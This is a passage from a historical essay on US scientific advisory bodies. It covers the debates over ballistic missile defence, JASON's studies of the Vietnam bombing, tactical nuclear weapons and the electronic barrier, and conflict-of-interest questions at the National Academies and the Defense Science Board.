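| Missiles arrive singly, without decoys, and Nike-Zeus works perfectly | $2 |
| Missiles arrive close together, typically within a minute or so | $4 |
| The same, with two convincing decoys for each warhead | $15 |

The panel concluded that at 15 to 1 the Soviet Union could outproduce any defence the United States chose to build. The Pentagon could not easily dismiss this, because its own analysts had produced the figures. The case was weaker in assuming that Soviet engineers would build good decoys, since as late as 1965 the committee had seen no evidence of a programme to do so. Panofsky answered that even a small US deployment would take six years and could not stay secret, so Soviet engineers would have plenty of time to develop decoys.

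### Kennedy's refusal and Johnson's decision

In its memorandum *Nike-Zeus* (1960), the committee opposed the plan for 70 batteries but saw valid arguments for deploying a few, which might stop an accidental launch or a small attack by another country. A year later the Pentagon proposed 12 batteries around six cities. Panofsky's panel suspected that planners had sized the plan to fit a budget that seemed reasonable, and pointed out that a small power could threaten a city outside the six.

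John Kennedy had attacked Eisenhower during the 1960 campaign for failing to deploy a missile defence, but in office he heard much the same advice. The Pentagon's research office told the new administration that the prospect of protecting cities from a mass Soviet attack was "bleak" and "has always been so" (DDRE, 1961). But General Maxwell Taylor, in his *Memorandum From the President's Military Representative* (1961), urged Kennedy to begin production "with enthusiasm and confidence". The national security adviser noted that most of the president's other advisers were against it.

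Late in 1962, the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended developing a better system, Nike-X, without committing to deploy it. Nike-X had a radar that could track many objects at once and an interceptor, Sprint, fast enough to be launched after the atmosphere had begun to separate decoys from warheads. Wiesner's panel had recommended both. They met some of the panel's objections, but McNamara still expected the Soviet Union to be able to overcome a good defence for a tenth to a half of its cost. Kennedy never ordered deployment.

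By 1965 the army was proposing a lighter system against China, which had tested its first atomic bomb the year before. The committee's strategic panel, now under the physicist Marvin Goldberger, reviewed it in *Proposed Army-BTL Ballistic Missile Defense System* and accepted that it could be very effective against China's first intercontinental missiles. But the high-altitude part of the system would not detect a missile fired from a submarine 100 nautical miles offshore, and decoys would soon exhaust its interceptors. The panel advised against deployment that year and suggested studying a simpler system that might cost as little as $1 billion. The panel was unanimous, which surprised Spurgeon Keeny, the White House aide who drafted the report, because he had not expected such a politically mixed group to agree on anything. Later events supported its advice to wait, since China did not field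 an intercontinental missile until about 1981.

Lyndon Johnson heard the arguments directly in January 1967, when McNamara brought the Joint Chiefs of Staff together with past and present science advisers. The White House notes, *Meeting with the President, January 4, 1967* (1967), contain little about decoys. Wiesner and George Kistiakowsky, another former adviser, talked mostly about the arms race that a defence would start. All the science advisers opposed the Chiefs' plan to protect 25 cities, but they differed over a "thin" system. Killian hoped that it would not be necessary but thought it the most sensible choice if politics required a defence. Donald Hornig, the serving adviser, would tend to support a thin system if it helped in negotiations with Moscow. Summing up, Johnson said that the Chiefs wanted to go all the way and the scientists said no.

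In September McNamara announced a thin system aimed at China, later named Sentinel. Two Senate committee chairmen had demanded deployment, and four days earlier Richard Nixon had threatened to make the lack of a defence an election issue. Rathjens and Kaysen later attributed the decision to election-year politics. McNamara used much of his speech to argue against a larger system and cited seven eminent scientists who opposed one. Primack and von Hippel complained that he did not mention that all but one of them also opposed the system he was announcing. The notes of the January meeting only partly support this complaint, because Killian and Hornig had not ruled out such a system and two of the seven are not recorded as speaking. Still, McNamara gave no hint in the speech that most of the president's science advisers had advised against Sentinel.

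### The quarrel over Safeguard

Several of the scientists took their case to the public after failing to persuade the president. In March 1968 Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, who had both served on the committee's panels, explained the weaknesses of missile defence in *Scientific American*. Garwin later described the article in *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"* as a physics-based public summary of their work on those panels. They did not need to disclose any secrets because the relevant physics, such as the behaviour of a balloon in a vacuum, was not classified.

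A year later Bethe, Killian, Kistiakowsky and Herbert York, a former Pentagon research chief, testified against Sentinel before a Senate subcommittee. Some opponents admitted how little anybody knew. Wiesner said in Time's *The ABM* that analysts on both sides picked numbers that seemed rational and that "we use them to make whatever point serves our purpose".

In March 1969 President Nixon renamed the system Safeguard, moved its sites away from suburbs where residents had objected to nuclear weapons nearby, and made protecting Minuteman missile silos its main job. Silos are easier to defend than cities because the defence can succeed even if some are lost. York answered that an attacker could use up Safeguard's interceptors with small, inaccurate warheads and save its accurate ones for "a free ride" against the silos, as the Federation of American Scientists (1969) reported his argument.

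The administration tried to show that independent scientists supported Safeguard. David Packard, the deputy defence secretary, told senators that he had consulted Panofsky. Two days later Panofsky testified that they had met by accident at an airport and talked for about half an hour. He then told the senators why he thought Safeguard unwise. The Pentagon produced a list of consulted scientists that included the whole President's Science Advisory Committee, but admitted on further questioning that the committee had been consulted three days after Nixon announced his decision. Nearly all the committee's members thought the deployment senseless, and the administration asked them to keep quiet. It made an exception for Gordon MacDonald, whom it offered as a witness, but even he wanted only a very limited deployment while engineers developed a better defence for the silos. In August the Senate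 approved the first two sites by the vice-president's casting vote.

In 1970 the Pentagon's research director, John Foster, cited a review by a panel under Lawrence O'Neill, the head of a research institute with missile defence contracts. Foster testified that he had deliberately included opponents of Safeguard and had told the panel to put politics aside. He added that the panel's report "said that this equipment will do the job" that the Pentagon wanted. Two physicists on the panel, Goldberger and Sidney Drell, wrote to the subcommittee. Goldberger said that the report did not support the Pentagon's case, and Drell said that Foster had attributed to them recommendations they had not made.

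The Pentagon released the report that July. It concluded that engineers could devise a more cost-effective defence for Minuteman than the proposed phase of Safeguard, and it recorded no consensus on defending the population against China. Foster's claim did not flatly contradict the report, because equipment can do a job and still be a poor buy. But senators were deciding whether to buy it, and he had left out the panel's main conclusion on that question. The panel had reached an inconvenient finding despite O'Neill's contracts. The office that owned the report later misrepresented it, and this came to light because two members were willing to contradict a senior official in public.

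Foster had a fair point about politics, since many of the scientists also opposed missile defence on strategic grounds and stressed the technical objections partly to win over senators who did not share those views. But the committee's panels had been making the same technical objections since 1959 in secret, with no audience to win over. Some officials were also privately worried about Safeguard. According to a White House memorandum (1970), the army was running down the system's ability to protect Minuteman because it wanted to promote a different design. The writer feared that "if -- or rather when" this leaked, it would help the opposition.

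The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences by treaty in 1972. The army completed one Safeguard site, in North Dakota. The site never faced an attack, and the army shut it down in 1976 after only months of full operation.

### The supersonic airliner and the end of the committee

Garwin was also involved in a public dispute over a supersonic airliner. In March 1969 he led a panel that advised Nixon to withdraw government support from the project, and he later testified against it in Congress. The White House refused to release his report. When Congressman Henry Reuss asked about it, Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, replied that it would be "unfortunate" to leave the impression that the report was highly critical. Primack and von Hippel concluded that DuBridge meant to deceive. Two environmentalists sued for the report, and the White House released it in August 1971,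 five months after Congress had stopped funding the airliner.

The administration's grievance had some merit, because a president may be less frank with confidential advisers who might later campaign against the decision. The advisers could reply that Congress was voting on the same projects, and that officials were citing their names while withholding what they had written.

Nixon abolished the committee in early 1973. Guyford Stever, the director of the National Science Foundation, took over some of its duties. In *In War and Peace*, Stever (2002) wrote that the public challenges over missile defence and the airliner were "certainly" an immediate reason for the abolition, and the one people always mentioned. He was well placed to know, although he was writing almost thirty years later.

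Dissent cannot fully explain the committee's abolition, because its influence had been declining for a decade. In Roland's account, Kennedy preferred to deal with individuals, and Johnson found the committee elitist and resented members who criticised the Vietnam War. Johnson also had older grievances. In The Harvard Crimson's *Presidential advisors: why so much secrecy?*, Kistiakowsky recalled that Johnson believed scientists were against him, and Wiesner agreed that they had been, at least over the manned space programme. Johnson nevertheless kept the committee. Nixon's reorganisation abolished it along with the Office of Emergency Preparedness and the National Aeronautics and Space Council, neither of which had campaigned against him.

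Nixon most likely abolished the committee because he was cutting the White House staff anyway and, after the quarrels, had no wish to keep a body he rarely used. He waited until after his re-election, about two years after the worst of the quarrels, which suggests that he was in no hurry. The dissenters did not lose what Oppenheimer had lost in the hydrogen bomb quarrel, and Garwin and Drell went on advising the government for decades. But the presidency lost its own source of advice on weapons. Nixon told Congress that he would rely mainly on the Defense Department for advice on military technology, the arrangement that Eisenhower had set up the committee to avoid.

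## JASON and the Vietnam War, 1966 to 1972

George Kistiakowsky and Jerome Wiesner, two former White House science advisers who opposed missile defence, also helped start an inquiry into the Vietnam War. American aircraft had been bombing North Vietnam since early 1965 in a campaign called Rolling Thunder. Officials said publicly that the aim was to stop men and supplies from reaching communist forces in South Vietnam, but privately they also hoped to break the Hanoi government's will. A year later the bombing had achieved neither aim, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, wanted to hit more targets.

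### The strikes on oil storage

The Chiefs most wanted to bomb North Vietnam's oil supplies. The country had no wells or refineries, imported nearly all its fuel through the port of Haiphong, and had 97% of its storage capacity at 13 sites. According to *Bombing As a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972), a staff study by Robert Biles for the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, the Chiefs argued in November 1965 that attacking no other set of targets would do as much damage to the North's ability to move supplies. They expected the oil system to recover very poorly from an attack. Admiral Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, predicted that a properly run campaign would bring the enemy to the conference table or make the insurgency "wither from lack of support".

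The intelligence agencies were sceptical at first. Biles, who had only part of the record, thought they tended to adjust their estimates as pressure for more bombing grew. But he found no sign that any major agency expected bombing to reduce support for the war below its current level. Several agencies, however, suggested that heavier raids, combined with more American troops, might eventually break Hanoi's will.

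The strikes began on 29 June 1966, and within about a month they had destroyed 70% of the North's bulk fuel storage. Tankers then anchored off Haiphong and unloaded into barges, usually at night. More fuel came in drums, which workers could hide almost anywhere, and the North had begun spreading out its stocks a year earlier. By September the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Pentagon's own intelligence agency agreed that there was no evidence of a shortage. The Joint Chiefs were right that bombers could destroy the tanks, but they had greatly overestimated how much the North needed them.

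### Why the bombing had so little effect

The scientists were already at work by then. Kistiakowsky, Wiesner and two colleagues had offered in the spring to organise a summer study. The Pentagon's secret history of the air war, *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a*, leaves open the possibility that the idea came from inside the Pentagon. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, accepted the offer in April and asked them to look broadly at "technical possibilities" in the war. Ten days later he told his aide John McNaughton that the group should consider, among other things, a "fence" across the infiltration trails.

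JASON did the study through the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre under contract to the Pentagon that then administered JASON. The group grew to 67 people, including 20 institute staff, and began in June with ten days of secret briefings by the Pentagon, the CIA, the State Department and the White House. Seymour Deitchman, an institute analyst who worked with JASON's members, recalled that the seemingly endless bombing troubled them and that they wanted to help find a way out (Deitchman, in *An Insider's Account*).

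The JASON scientists had no figures of their own on North Vietnam, so they used government intelligence. The intelligence agencies had mostly counted what the bombs destroyed, but the scientists asked whether Hanoi needed those things to fight in the South. They concluded that as of July 1966 the bombing had had "no measurable direct effect" on Hanoi's ability to support the war there at the current level.

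Their explanation began with North Vietnam's economy, in which most people grew rice with hand tools and water buffalo and the small industrial sector made little of military value. The Soviet Union and China supplied most of the essential weapons that the forces in the South needed from outside, so the factories that made these weapons were in countries the United States was not going to bomb. North Vietnam served as a "logistic funnel", and its roads, railways and waterways could carry much more than passed through it. When bombs cut a route, repair crews built bypasses, replaced bridges with fords and ferries, and moved traffic at night.

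The central point was that the supply roads had spare capacity. Officials in Washington later estimated that traffic on some of the main roads into Laos used less than 15% of what those roads could carry. Bombing would have reduced supplies on those roads only if it removed more than 85% of their capacity, and did so faster than crews could restore it.

Foreign aid also more than covered the damage. JASON returned to the subject in late 1967, and its two studies give these estimates:

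| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from bombing | About $86 million by mid-July 1966 | More than $370 million by late 1967 |
| Aid from communist allies | $250 million to $400 million in 1965 alone | Almost $1.6 billion since the bombing began |

The bombing had not visibly weakened Hanoi's will either. The scientists cited historical research showing that a direct attack on a society tends to strengthen support for its government. They also found no firm basis for saying whether there was "any feasible level of effort that would achieve these objectives".

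The Joint Chiefs blamed political restrictions for the bombing's limited effect. Early in 1966 the CIA had reported that the restrictions effectively protected almost 80% of North Vietnam's modern industry from attack, and the Chiefs complained that gradual escalation had given Hanoi time to adapt. JASON accepted that the restrictions had made the bombing less effective but denied that they could explain why it had achieved so little. Nobody could establish what an all-out attack in 1965 would have done, because none had been tried.

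### Whether the study changed McNamara's mind

The Pentagon's historians thought the first study had a "powerful and perhaps decisive influence" on McNamara. Deitchman remembered him declining the briefing because he had already read the report and marked pages to ask about. On 6 September he flew to Massachusetts for a longer discussion with the scientists. In October, after visiting Vietnam, he advised President Johnson to stop increasing the bombing, in a memorandum that used much of the scientists' analysis.

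McNamara had doubts before the scientists began. In January 1966 Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, wrote to McNaughton that bombing was failing and proposed a barrier across the trails instead. About six weeks later McNaughton sent McNamara a lightly revised version, which stated that there was no evidence that bombing meaningfully reduced the North's capacity or will to support the war. *McNamara in Crisis, 1966–1968* quotes a February entry from McNaughton's diary, in which McNamara says that the United States should give countries facing covert insurgencies only advice and material help. The entry is better evidence of doubts about the ground war than about the bombing, because he went on to mention bombing the North as an acceptable alternative. The failure of the oil strikes, which he had recommended, then gave him a reason to doubt the bombing too.

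The study probably confirmed a view McNamara was already forming and gave him something to propose in place of more bombing. The historians wrote only that the reports "apparently" had a dramatic impact on him, and they inferred much of this from how quickly he adopted the barrier. But by Deitchman's account, McNaughton was unhappy that the data on casualties and infiltration were too poor to show whether he had a winning strategy, and he treated this as a failure of the study.

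Few people could use the finding, because outside McNamara's office only the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and Walt Rostow, the president's national security adviser, received copies. The Chiefs objected to McNamara's October memorandum on the day he sent it, calling the bombing one of the president's two "trump cards". Congress heard the conclusion from McNamara, who told senators in January 1967 that no bombing he could contemplate would significantly reduce the flow to the South. Many senators concluded the opposite. In August the Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee's *Air War Against North Vietnam* (1967) blamed "overly restrictive controls" for holding back air power, and the president authorised more targets.

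JASON's second study, finished in December 1967, was blunter. Its members again found "no measurable effect" on Hanoi's ability to support the war, and noted that more than 86,000 men had infiltrated the South in 1966. They examined nine other ways to use air power, including mining the ports and attacking the dikes, and could not devise a campaign that would reduce the flow of men. The one success they credited to the bombing was a brief rise in South Vietnamese morale after each escalation. According to *The Air War in North Vietnam*, the second volume of the Pentagon's history, Paul Warnke, who had taken over McNaughton's post, had parts reworked to remove errors of logic before sending the study on in January 1968. McNamara had decided to leave by then.

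Other analysts reached similar conclusions that winter. The Pentagon's systems analysis office estimated that bombing had cost the North $294 million in lost output and that extra foreign aid had brought in $490 million. Even Admiral Sharp, whose report for 1967 was optimistic, acknowledged that the North had about as many trucks, railway wagons and boats as at the start of the year.

JASON's finding had a weakness, however, because an effect that nobody can measure may still exist. Without the bombing, the flow might have grown faster. A joint study by the military staff and Pentagon civilians judged the intelligence too uncertain to show whether bombing was limiting Hanoi's support for the war. A separate Joint Chiefs of Staff paper, *An Evaluation of the Effects of the Air Campaign Against North Vietnam*, argued that nobody could properly judge the air campaign apart from the fighting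 in the South. JASON had similarly criticised how intelligence agencies assessed the bombing, but it saw no sign that supplies were what limited the fighting, and thought the flow depended on what Hanoi wanted to send.

Johnson restricted the bombing in March 1968 and halted it later that year. The Pentagon's historians thought JASON and the other analysts had laid the groundwork for these decisions. But the Tet offensive, a wave of communist attacks across South Vietnam, and a presidential primary came between JASON's secret report and the March decision. These events were at least as likely to have influenced Johnson as the report, which repeated what McNamara had been telling him for over a year.

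The record from 1965 to 1968 strongly supports JASON's judgement of the bombing campaign it was asked about, but is weaker evidence about later bombing. By 1972 the North was attacking with tanks and heavy artillery, which need far more fuel and ammunition than guerrillas do. Biles thought that renewed bombing and the mining of the ports might considerably reduce the North's capacity for that kind of war.

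### The study of nuclear weapons

Four scientists who attended the 1966 summer session also studied the possible use of nuclear weapons in the Vietnam War, although by their own account nobody had asked them to. In *What is JASON?* (2003), the physicist Freeman Dyson recalled hearing a senior officer with access to Johnson suggest at a party that the United States might "toss in a nuke from time to time". Dyson could not tell whether the man was joking. In an interview recorded in 1998, Web of Stories' *Misconceptions about JASON in Vietnam*, he had identified the speaker as General Maxwell Taylor. Deitchman instead thought the topic had been part of the programme that JASON agreed with McNamara, although he could not swear to it.

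The result was a secret report dated March 1967, *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (Dyson, Gomer and colleagues, 1967). The four men spent only three man-months on it and called most of their conclusions tentative. They assumed that both sides would use nuclear weapons only against military targets in the war zone, and went through the targets one by one.

| Target | What nuclear weapons could do | Main limitation |
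|---|---|---|
| Troops | Cause about 100 casualties per strike in war games | Real units moved in small groups under trees |
| Airfields | Quickly close the ten still working | None of importance |
| Bridges | Destroy them more surely than ordinary bombs | Guided conventional weapons might do nearly as well |
| Tunnels | Collapse even deep ones | Attackers had to know where they were, and fallout could reach Saigon or Cambodia |
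| Forest trails | Block them with fallen trees | Workers could cut new trails |

Finding troops was harder than killing them. In one exercise, observers in a fast aircraft flew over military targets eight times and spotted none. This problem had not arisen in the war games, because the players committed large forces to intense battles within a few days. Dyson and his colleagues expected longer games to end in stalemate, because the enemy would retreat into the forest.

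Blocking the trails with fallen trees looked more promising, but "a tree can only be blown down once". The scientists guessed that one man could clear ten feet of trail a day. At that rate 50,000 men would clear about 2,800 miles in a month, so even several hundred large weapons would close the routes for only weeks or months. A fully nuclear version of Rolling Thunder would need about 3,000 weapons a year.

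American forces, by contrast, were excellent targets because they were concentrated in 14 bases. These contained about 70 target areas, each some two miles across and packed with men and equipment. A coordinated guerrilla attack with about 100 ten-kiloton weapons would practically destroy the American ability to fight in Vietnam. Such an attack was unlikely, because the known Soviet weapons were heavy and China could not supply enough. But a few explosions at intervals would still kill thousands, and the scientists outlined how guerrillas might bring a bomb into a base by captured truck or small boat. Blast shelters could protect much of the force for about a tenth of what the United States had invested in its bases, but building them would take time and alert the enemy. The scientists also feared that a Soviet reply in kind would encourage insurgents elsewhere to seek nuclear weapons.

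The report's four authors deliberately left out moral arguments, unlike the General Advisory Committee, which had put its moral case against the hydrogen bomb in signed annexes in 1949. Steven Weinberg, one of the four, thought that raising ethics at all would make readers doubt their impartiality. He later said the analysis was honest but admitted that its conclusions were "pretty much what we expected from the beginning" (Weinberg, in *What is JASON?*). Had he expected different ones, he would not have helped to write it. That is a reason to read the report sceptically, but the report does concede that nuclear weapons would work well against airfields, and its main argument, about exposed bases, does not depend on the authors' motives.

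There is little evidence that the report changed anything. Dyson recalled no official reaction, and Weinberg never learned whether anyone had seriously proposed using the weapons. Harold Brown, who had been the Pentagon's research chief until about the time of the study, did not remember a briefing on it. Deitchman heard no more talk of nuclear weapons after he returned to the Pentagon that autumn, and inferred that McNamara had stopped it. But in February 1968 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs asked for a study of nuclear options to relieve Khe Sanh, a besieged Marine base.

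### The electronic barrier

JASON also gave McNamara the fence he had asked about. Its design, in Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues (1966), in *Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier*, relied on aircraft more than on walls or troops. It had one section against people on foot and another against trucks, and was meant to work like this:

1. Aircraft would scatter small mines over the trails, along with noisemakers the size of an aspirin that went off underfoot.
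2. Microphones dropped from the air would pick up the explosions, or the sound of trucks on the roads.
3. Patrol aircraft would listen to the microphones day and night and call in bombers.
4. The bombers would drop cluster bombs, and other aircraft would replace the mines.

Each month the system would use about 20 million mines, 10,000 cluster bombs, 1,600 sensors and perhaps 25 million noisemakers. The scientists put the cost at about $800 million a year. They warned that the North Vietnamese would learn to cope with the first version, perhaps quickly, by sweeping the mines, building shelters or fooling the sensors. They expected a continuing "battle of the barrier" that would require ever better equipment.

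Deitchman recalled telling McNamara that the barrier had about a one in twenty chance of success. If his memory was right, the warning did not reach the White House. McNamara told Johnson in October that the barrier might have shortcomings at first but that he believed it could "be made effective in time". He put the cost at about $1 billion and had already appointed a general to build it. Admiral Sharp called the scheme impracticable, and the Chiefs worried that the money would come out of existing programmes.

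The barrier was meant to replace the heavy bombing of the North, as Fisher had proposed. JASON's version needed about 500 strike flights a month, when American aircraft were flying 12,000 a month against the North. The United States instead used it in addition to the bombing. According to Correll's *Igloo White*, the "McNamara Line" across Vietnam became a programme that dropped 20,000 sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route through Laos, where they helped aircraft find trucks to attack. The equipment for detecting people on foot went to Khe Sanh. Deitchman, who had helped to design it, believed that it did much to end the siege by locating the North Vietnamese for artillery and bombers.

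Officials disagreed about the results in Laos. According to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations study, a government review in early 1969 found broad agreement that air attacks were destroying 20% to 35% of the supplies moving through the country. The Chiefs and the command in Saigon believed the enemy could not replace them. McNamara's former office and the CIA replied that the forces in the South needed only 10 to 15 truckloads a day. To deliver 15 after losing 35% on the way, Hanoi had to send about 23. If those estimates were right, the use of sensors had not overcome the problem that JASON had identified in the bombing of the North, because Hanoi needed to deliver so little that it could lose a large share of its shipments and still supply its forces.

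JASON had been candid about the barrier's weaknesses, but its assignment had steered it towards the project. The Pentagon's historians thought that after telling McNamara so bluntly that the bombing was failing, the scientists were "under some obligation" to offer an alternative, and they chose the one he had suggested.

### The protests against JASON

Newspapers began publishing the Pentagon Papers in June 1971. The documents showed that JASON had condemned the bombing, but also that some of the country's best-known physicists had designed a system of mines, sensors and cluster bombs. Protesters harassed JASON members at universities and abroad, and the confrontations were especially bad at Columbia University. Dyson said that protesters had physically harassed Sidney Drell and that Murray Gell-Mann had suffered too.

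Dyson thought the public had wrongly blamed JASON for the barrier, which he said was the work of "JASON East", a separate group in Massachusetts that had borrowed JASON's name and administration. The study's organisers were based in Massachusetts, but the title page of the barrier report carries JASON's name and lists Gell-Mann and several other members among its contributors. Deitchman also remembered working on the design with JASON members at their summer session in California.

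The war had divided the group long before the leak. Weinberg recalled that some members saw it as a military problem they could help with, some thought winning was the best way to end it, and others, including himself, wanted nothing to do with it. Several members resigned. Edwin Salpeter told Dyson that he objected to any association with the government at that time, whatever the project. Dyson stayed. He had worked for Bomber Command in the Second World War and had concluded that the worse a government behaved, the more he needed to talk to it.

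Secrecy made it harder for members to defend themselves. The nuclear report's title and its authors' names had become public, but its contents had not, so colleagues in Europe saw Dyson's name on what looked like a plan to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam. Neither he nor Weinberg could reveal that they had argued against using them. Kucia writes in *U.S. Scientists Studied, Rejected Nukes in Vietnam* that the public could finally read the report in March 2003, 36 years after its completion.

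## Conflicts of interest and blunt reports at the Defense Science Board and National Academies, 1975 to 2004

While protesters were accusing JASON of helping the Pentagon too much in Vietnam, the National Academy of Sciences faced a milder version of the same complaint. The journalist Philip Boffey studied the Academy for more than two years, sponsored by the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader's research centre. In *The Brain Bank of America* (1975), he argued that the Academy had become a "creature of the government" that mostly supported official policy.

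Kirkus Reviews (1975) summarised several of Boffey's cases. When an Academy group criticised the Atomic Energy Commission's plans for radioactive waste, the Commission insisted that the Academy disband the group. The Academy's committee on food additives took money from the food industry. A vague report glossed over the sonic boom of the supersonic airliner, and the Academy retracted it only under pressure from its own members. The reviewer called the problem "co-option rather than corruption", since Boffey complained mainly about narrow questions and timid wording, not bought conclusions. Sponsors had good reason to want even a timid report, because it could carry the Academy's approval, which one Pentagon official described as "the endorsement of the Gods".

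### The defoliation studies

The Pentagon sought that approval for its use of herbicides in Vietnam, where American aircraft had been spraying forests and crops since the early 1960s. In 1967 it hired the Midwest Research Institute, a non-profit contractor, to study the ecological effects. According to Time's *Defoliating Viet Nam*, the institute's scientists reviewed 1,500 articles and interviewed more than 140 ecologists and herbicide experts between August and December, but had no authority to investigate in Vietnam. They had so far found no evidence of long-range damage. Because the institute had many lucrative government contracts, the Pentagon worried about charges of bias and asked the Academy to evaluate the report before releasing it.

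Huddle (1969), in *A Technology Assessment of the Vietnam Defoliant Matter*, traced herbicide warfare to the botanist E. J. Kraus, who told a wartime Academy committee that plant hormones might destroy enemy crops. The army went on to test nearly 1,100 substances. The terms of the new review, a quarter of a century later, mattered more than this old connection. The Academy's reviewers thought the institute had done a creditable job with the published literature, but acknowledged that the literature contained much less about heavy or repeated spraying. Because the institute had judged only published work and the Academy had judged only the institute's report, both could do their work honestly without anyone examining a sprayed forest.

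In the summer of 1970 the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a membership society, sent a group led by the Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson to South Vietnam to examine the effects of military spraying on crops and forests. Primack and von Hippel describe the trip in *Matthew Meselson and the United States Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare*, a chapter of *Advice and Dissent*. Army officials told the group that nobody lived in one mountain valley where aircraft had repeatedly sprayed crops. Meselson found dwellings there on aerial photographs, and later obtained the army's own figure of 17,000 civilians. The group also photographed mangrove forests that were still bare years after spraying. In December, a few days before the group published its findings, the White House, which had seen a preview of them, announced that it would phase out the spraying. By then aircraft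 had sprayed almost a tenth of South Vietnam.

Congress then ordered a full study from the National Academy of Sciences, and the Pentagon paid for it. This time the Academy's committee had a wider charge and could work in Vietnam. *The Effects of Herbicides in South Vietnam* (1974) warned that the mangroves might need a century to recover, which was far less reassuring than the Academy's earlier answer.

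### The Academy's defenders and its new rules

In *Raiding the Academy*, a hostile review of Boffey's book in *Reason*, the scientist Reed pointed out that Boffey had found no Academy report that was factually wrong. This is a weak defence against a charge of narrowness, because a report can get every fact right and leave out the question that matters. Reed argued more convincingly that an industry has more reason to pay for a study when it believes the evidence is on its side, so sponsors would often get favourable reports even from honest panels. He also thought that experts with no industrial connections were usually not very good. He believed the Academy controlled bias by giving each panel an eminent "watchdog" from another field, but he inferred this from the membership lists in Boffey's book and offered no evidence that the Academy had planned it.

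The Academy responded partly by changing its procedures, and had begun doing so before Boffey published. In the early 1970s it set up a committee under George Kistiakowsky, the former White House adviser, to review reports before release, and started asking panel members to declare possible sources of bias. Kirkus Reviews credited it with removing some experts with ties to special interests. Boffey also wanted it to become financially independent of government and industry, which it has never done.

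By 1997, National Academy of Sciences reports carried a notice about balanced committees and outside review (National Academy of Sciences, 1997). That year a federal appeals court held that the Federal Advisory Committee Act applied to Academy committees. The Academies objected that this would let agencies supervise their panels, and Congress gave them separate rules, which do not ban all conflicts of interest. The consumer group CSPI noted in a critical report on the Academies that a panel may include a scientist with a direct conflict if the Academies consider that person's expertise essential.

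### Industry ties on the Pentagon's boards

Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), found plainer conflicts at the Defense Science Board (DSB). In the early 1980s a DSB task force reviewed a proposed Pentagon rule to standardise the computers built into weapons. Some firms made computers only for the military and stood to gain if the Pentagon settled on their designs. More than 25 firms already had contracts that followed the policy to some degree. GAO's *Objectivity of the Defense Science Board's Task Force on Embedded Computer Resources* (1982) found that 7 of the 11 members had financial interests in one or more of the firms with standardisation contracts. The members supported the rule. GAO's testimony to Congress, *The Defense Science Board's Task Force on Embedded Computer Resources Acquisition* (1982), concluded that nobody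 could rely on the task force for an independent assessment.

GAO was not entirely neutral, since it had already recommended that the Pentagon drop the rule. Some of the task force's advice held up, and years later GAO wrote that the task force's findings on how the Pentagon oversaw weapons computers "may still be appropriate today". The conflict of interest left outsiders unable to tell whether the members had backed the rule on its merits, but it did not show that they were wrong.

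The DSB's chairman responded by asking the Pentagon's inspector general to audit the board. The inspector examined 33 task forces and concluded in July 1983 that the objectivity of the board's recommendations was open to question. Reviews of members' financial interests looked perfunctory, and officials seemed to appoint people they knew instead of searching more widely.

The appointment procedure also gave the sponsor a large role. According to GAO's *Objectivity Of DOD's Senior Scientific Advisory Committees Can Be Better Assured* (1983), an official from the office that the advice would affect helped to recommend the panel's chairman, and then chose the members with that chairman, subject to the board's approval. The same official picked a Pentagon employee as the panel's executive secretary, whose duties included making sure that the panel met the sponsoring office's objectives.

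GAO itself looked mainly at the boards of the army, navy and air force. It read financial disclosure forms from 117 members of 18 panels and found that 32 of them, about 27%, worked for or had a financial interest in organisations that the panel's advice could affect. It identified two more from their employers alone. Thirty-five navy panel members had filed no forms, because the navy regarded them as employees of Catholic University, which handled their expenses under a grant. On some panels, serving officers or officials helped to write the reports or reach the decisions. These figures probably overstate the problem across all panels, because GAO picked subjects with large sums at stake. It did not check whether any panel's advice had benefited its members.

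The Pentagon tightened its procedures fairly quickly. GAO's *Followup Review of Department of Defense Actions to Correct Problems* (1984) found no apparent conflicts among the 24 members of three new DSB task forces. The board now asked whether a panel's work could have a "direct and predictable effect" on a member's firm. It kept an employee of a large computer contractor off a panel on supercomputers, but gave a waiver to a chairman whose company made parts for weapons that his panel might recommend. GAO cautioned that the three task forces' subjects were too broad to test the new standard properly. Its review also did not cover the harder cases that came later, such as the DSB's review of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. The Pentagon was still appointing industry experts to its boards in 2026.

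### Gulf War illness

A decade later the DSB took on a question in which the Pentagon had a greater interest than its contractors did. Thousands of American veterans of the 1991 war with Iraq had headaches, rashes, muscle pain and poor memory that doctors could not explain. Many suspected that low doses of nerve gas were the cause. A Czech team had reported detecting sarin, a nerve agent, and sulphur mustard at two sites in Saudi Arabia during the war, and the Pentagon was unsure how to interpret the report.

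John Deutch, then a senior Pentagon official, wrote the terms of reference. According to the Defense Science Board's overview of the study, they covered "all available intelligence" on chemical and biological exposure, as well as medical evidence on low doses of nerve agents and hazards such as oil-fire smoke. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel prize-winning geneticist, chaired the task force, whose members included the Harvard chemists George Whitesides and Paul Doty. The task force met six times between November 1993 and March 1994, according to the Department of Defense.

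The task force found no evidence of exposure to chemical or biological weapons, or to anything else in the environment, that could explain the illnesses, according to Chemical and Engineering News' *Chemical arms not cause of Gulf War syndrome*. It also saw no evidence that Iraq had used such weapons or that American troops had been exposed to them in Kuwait or Saudi Arabia. It mentioned one soldier who developed blisters, plausibly from mustard gas, after entering a bunker in Iraq.

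In June 1996 the Pentagon admitted that American troops had probably released nerve agent in March 1991, when army engineers blew up an ammunition depot at Khamisiyah in southern Iraq without knowing that some of the rockets contained sarin. It later estimated that the cloud might have reached almost 100,000 troops at low concentrations. Discover's *The Unfinished War* reported that the Pentagon had begun notifying soldiers of possible exposure, and described the news as indirect support for the idea that chemicals had caused the illness, though far from proof.

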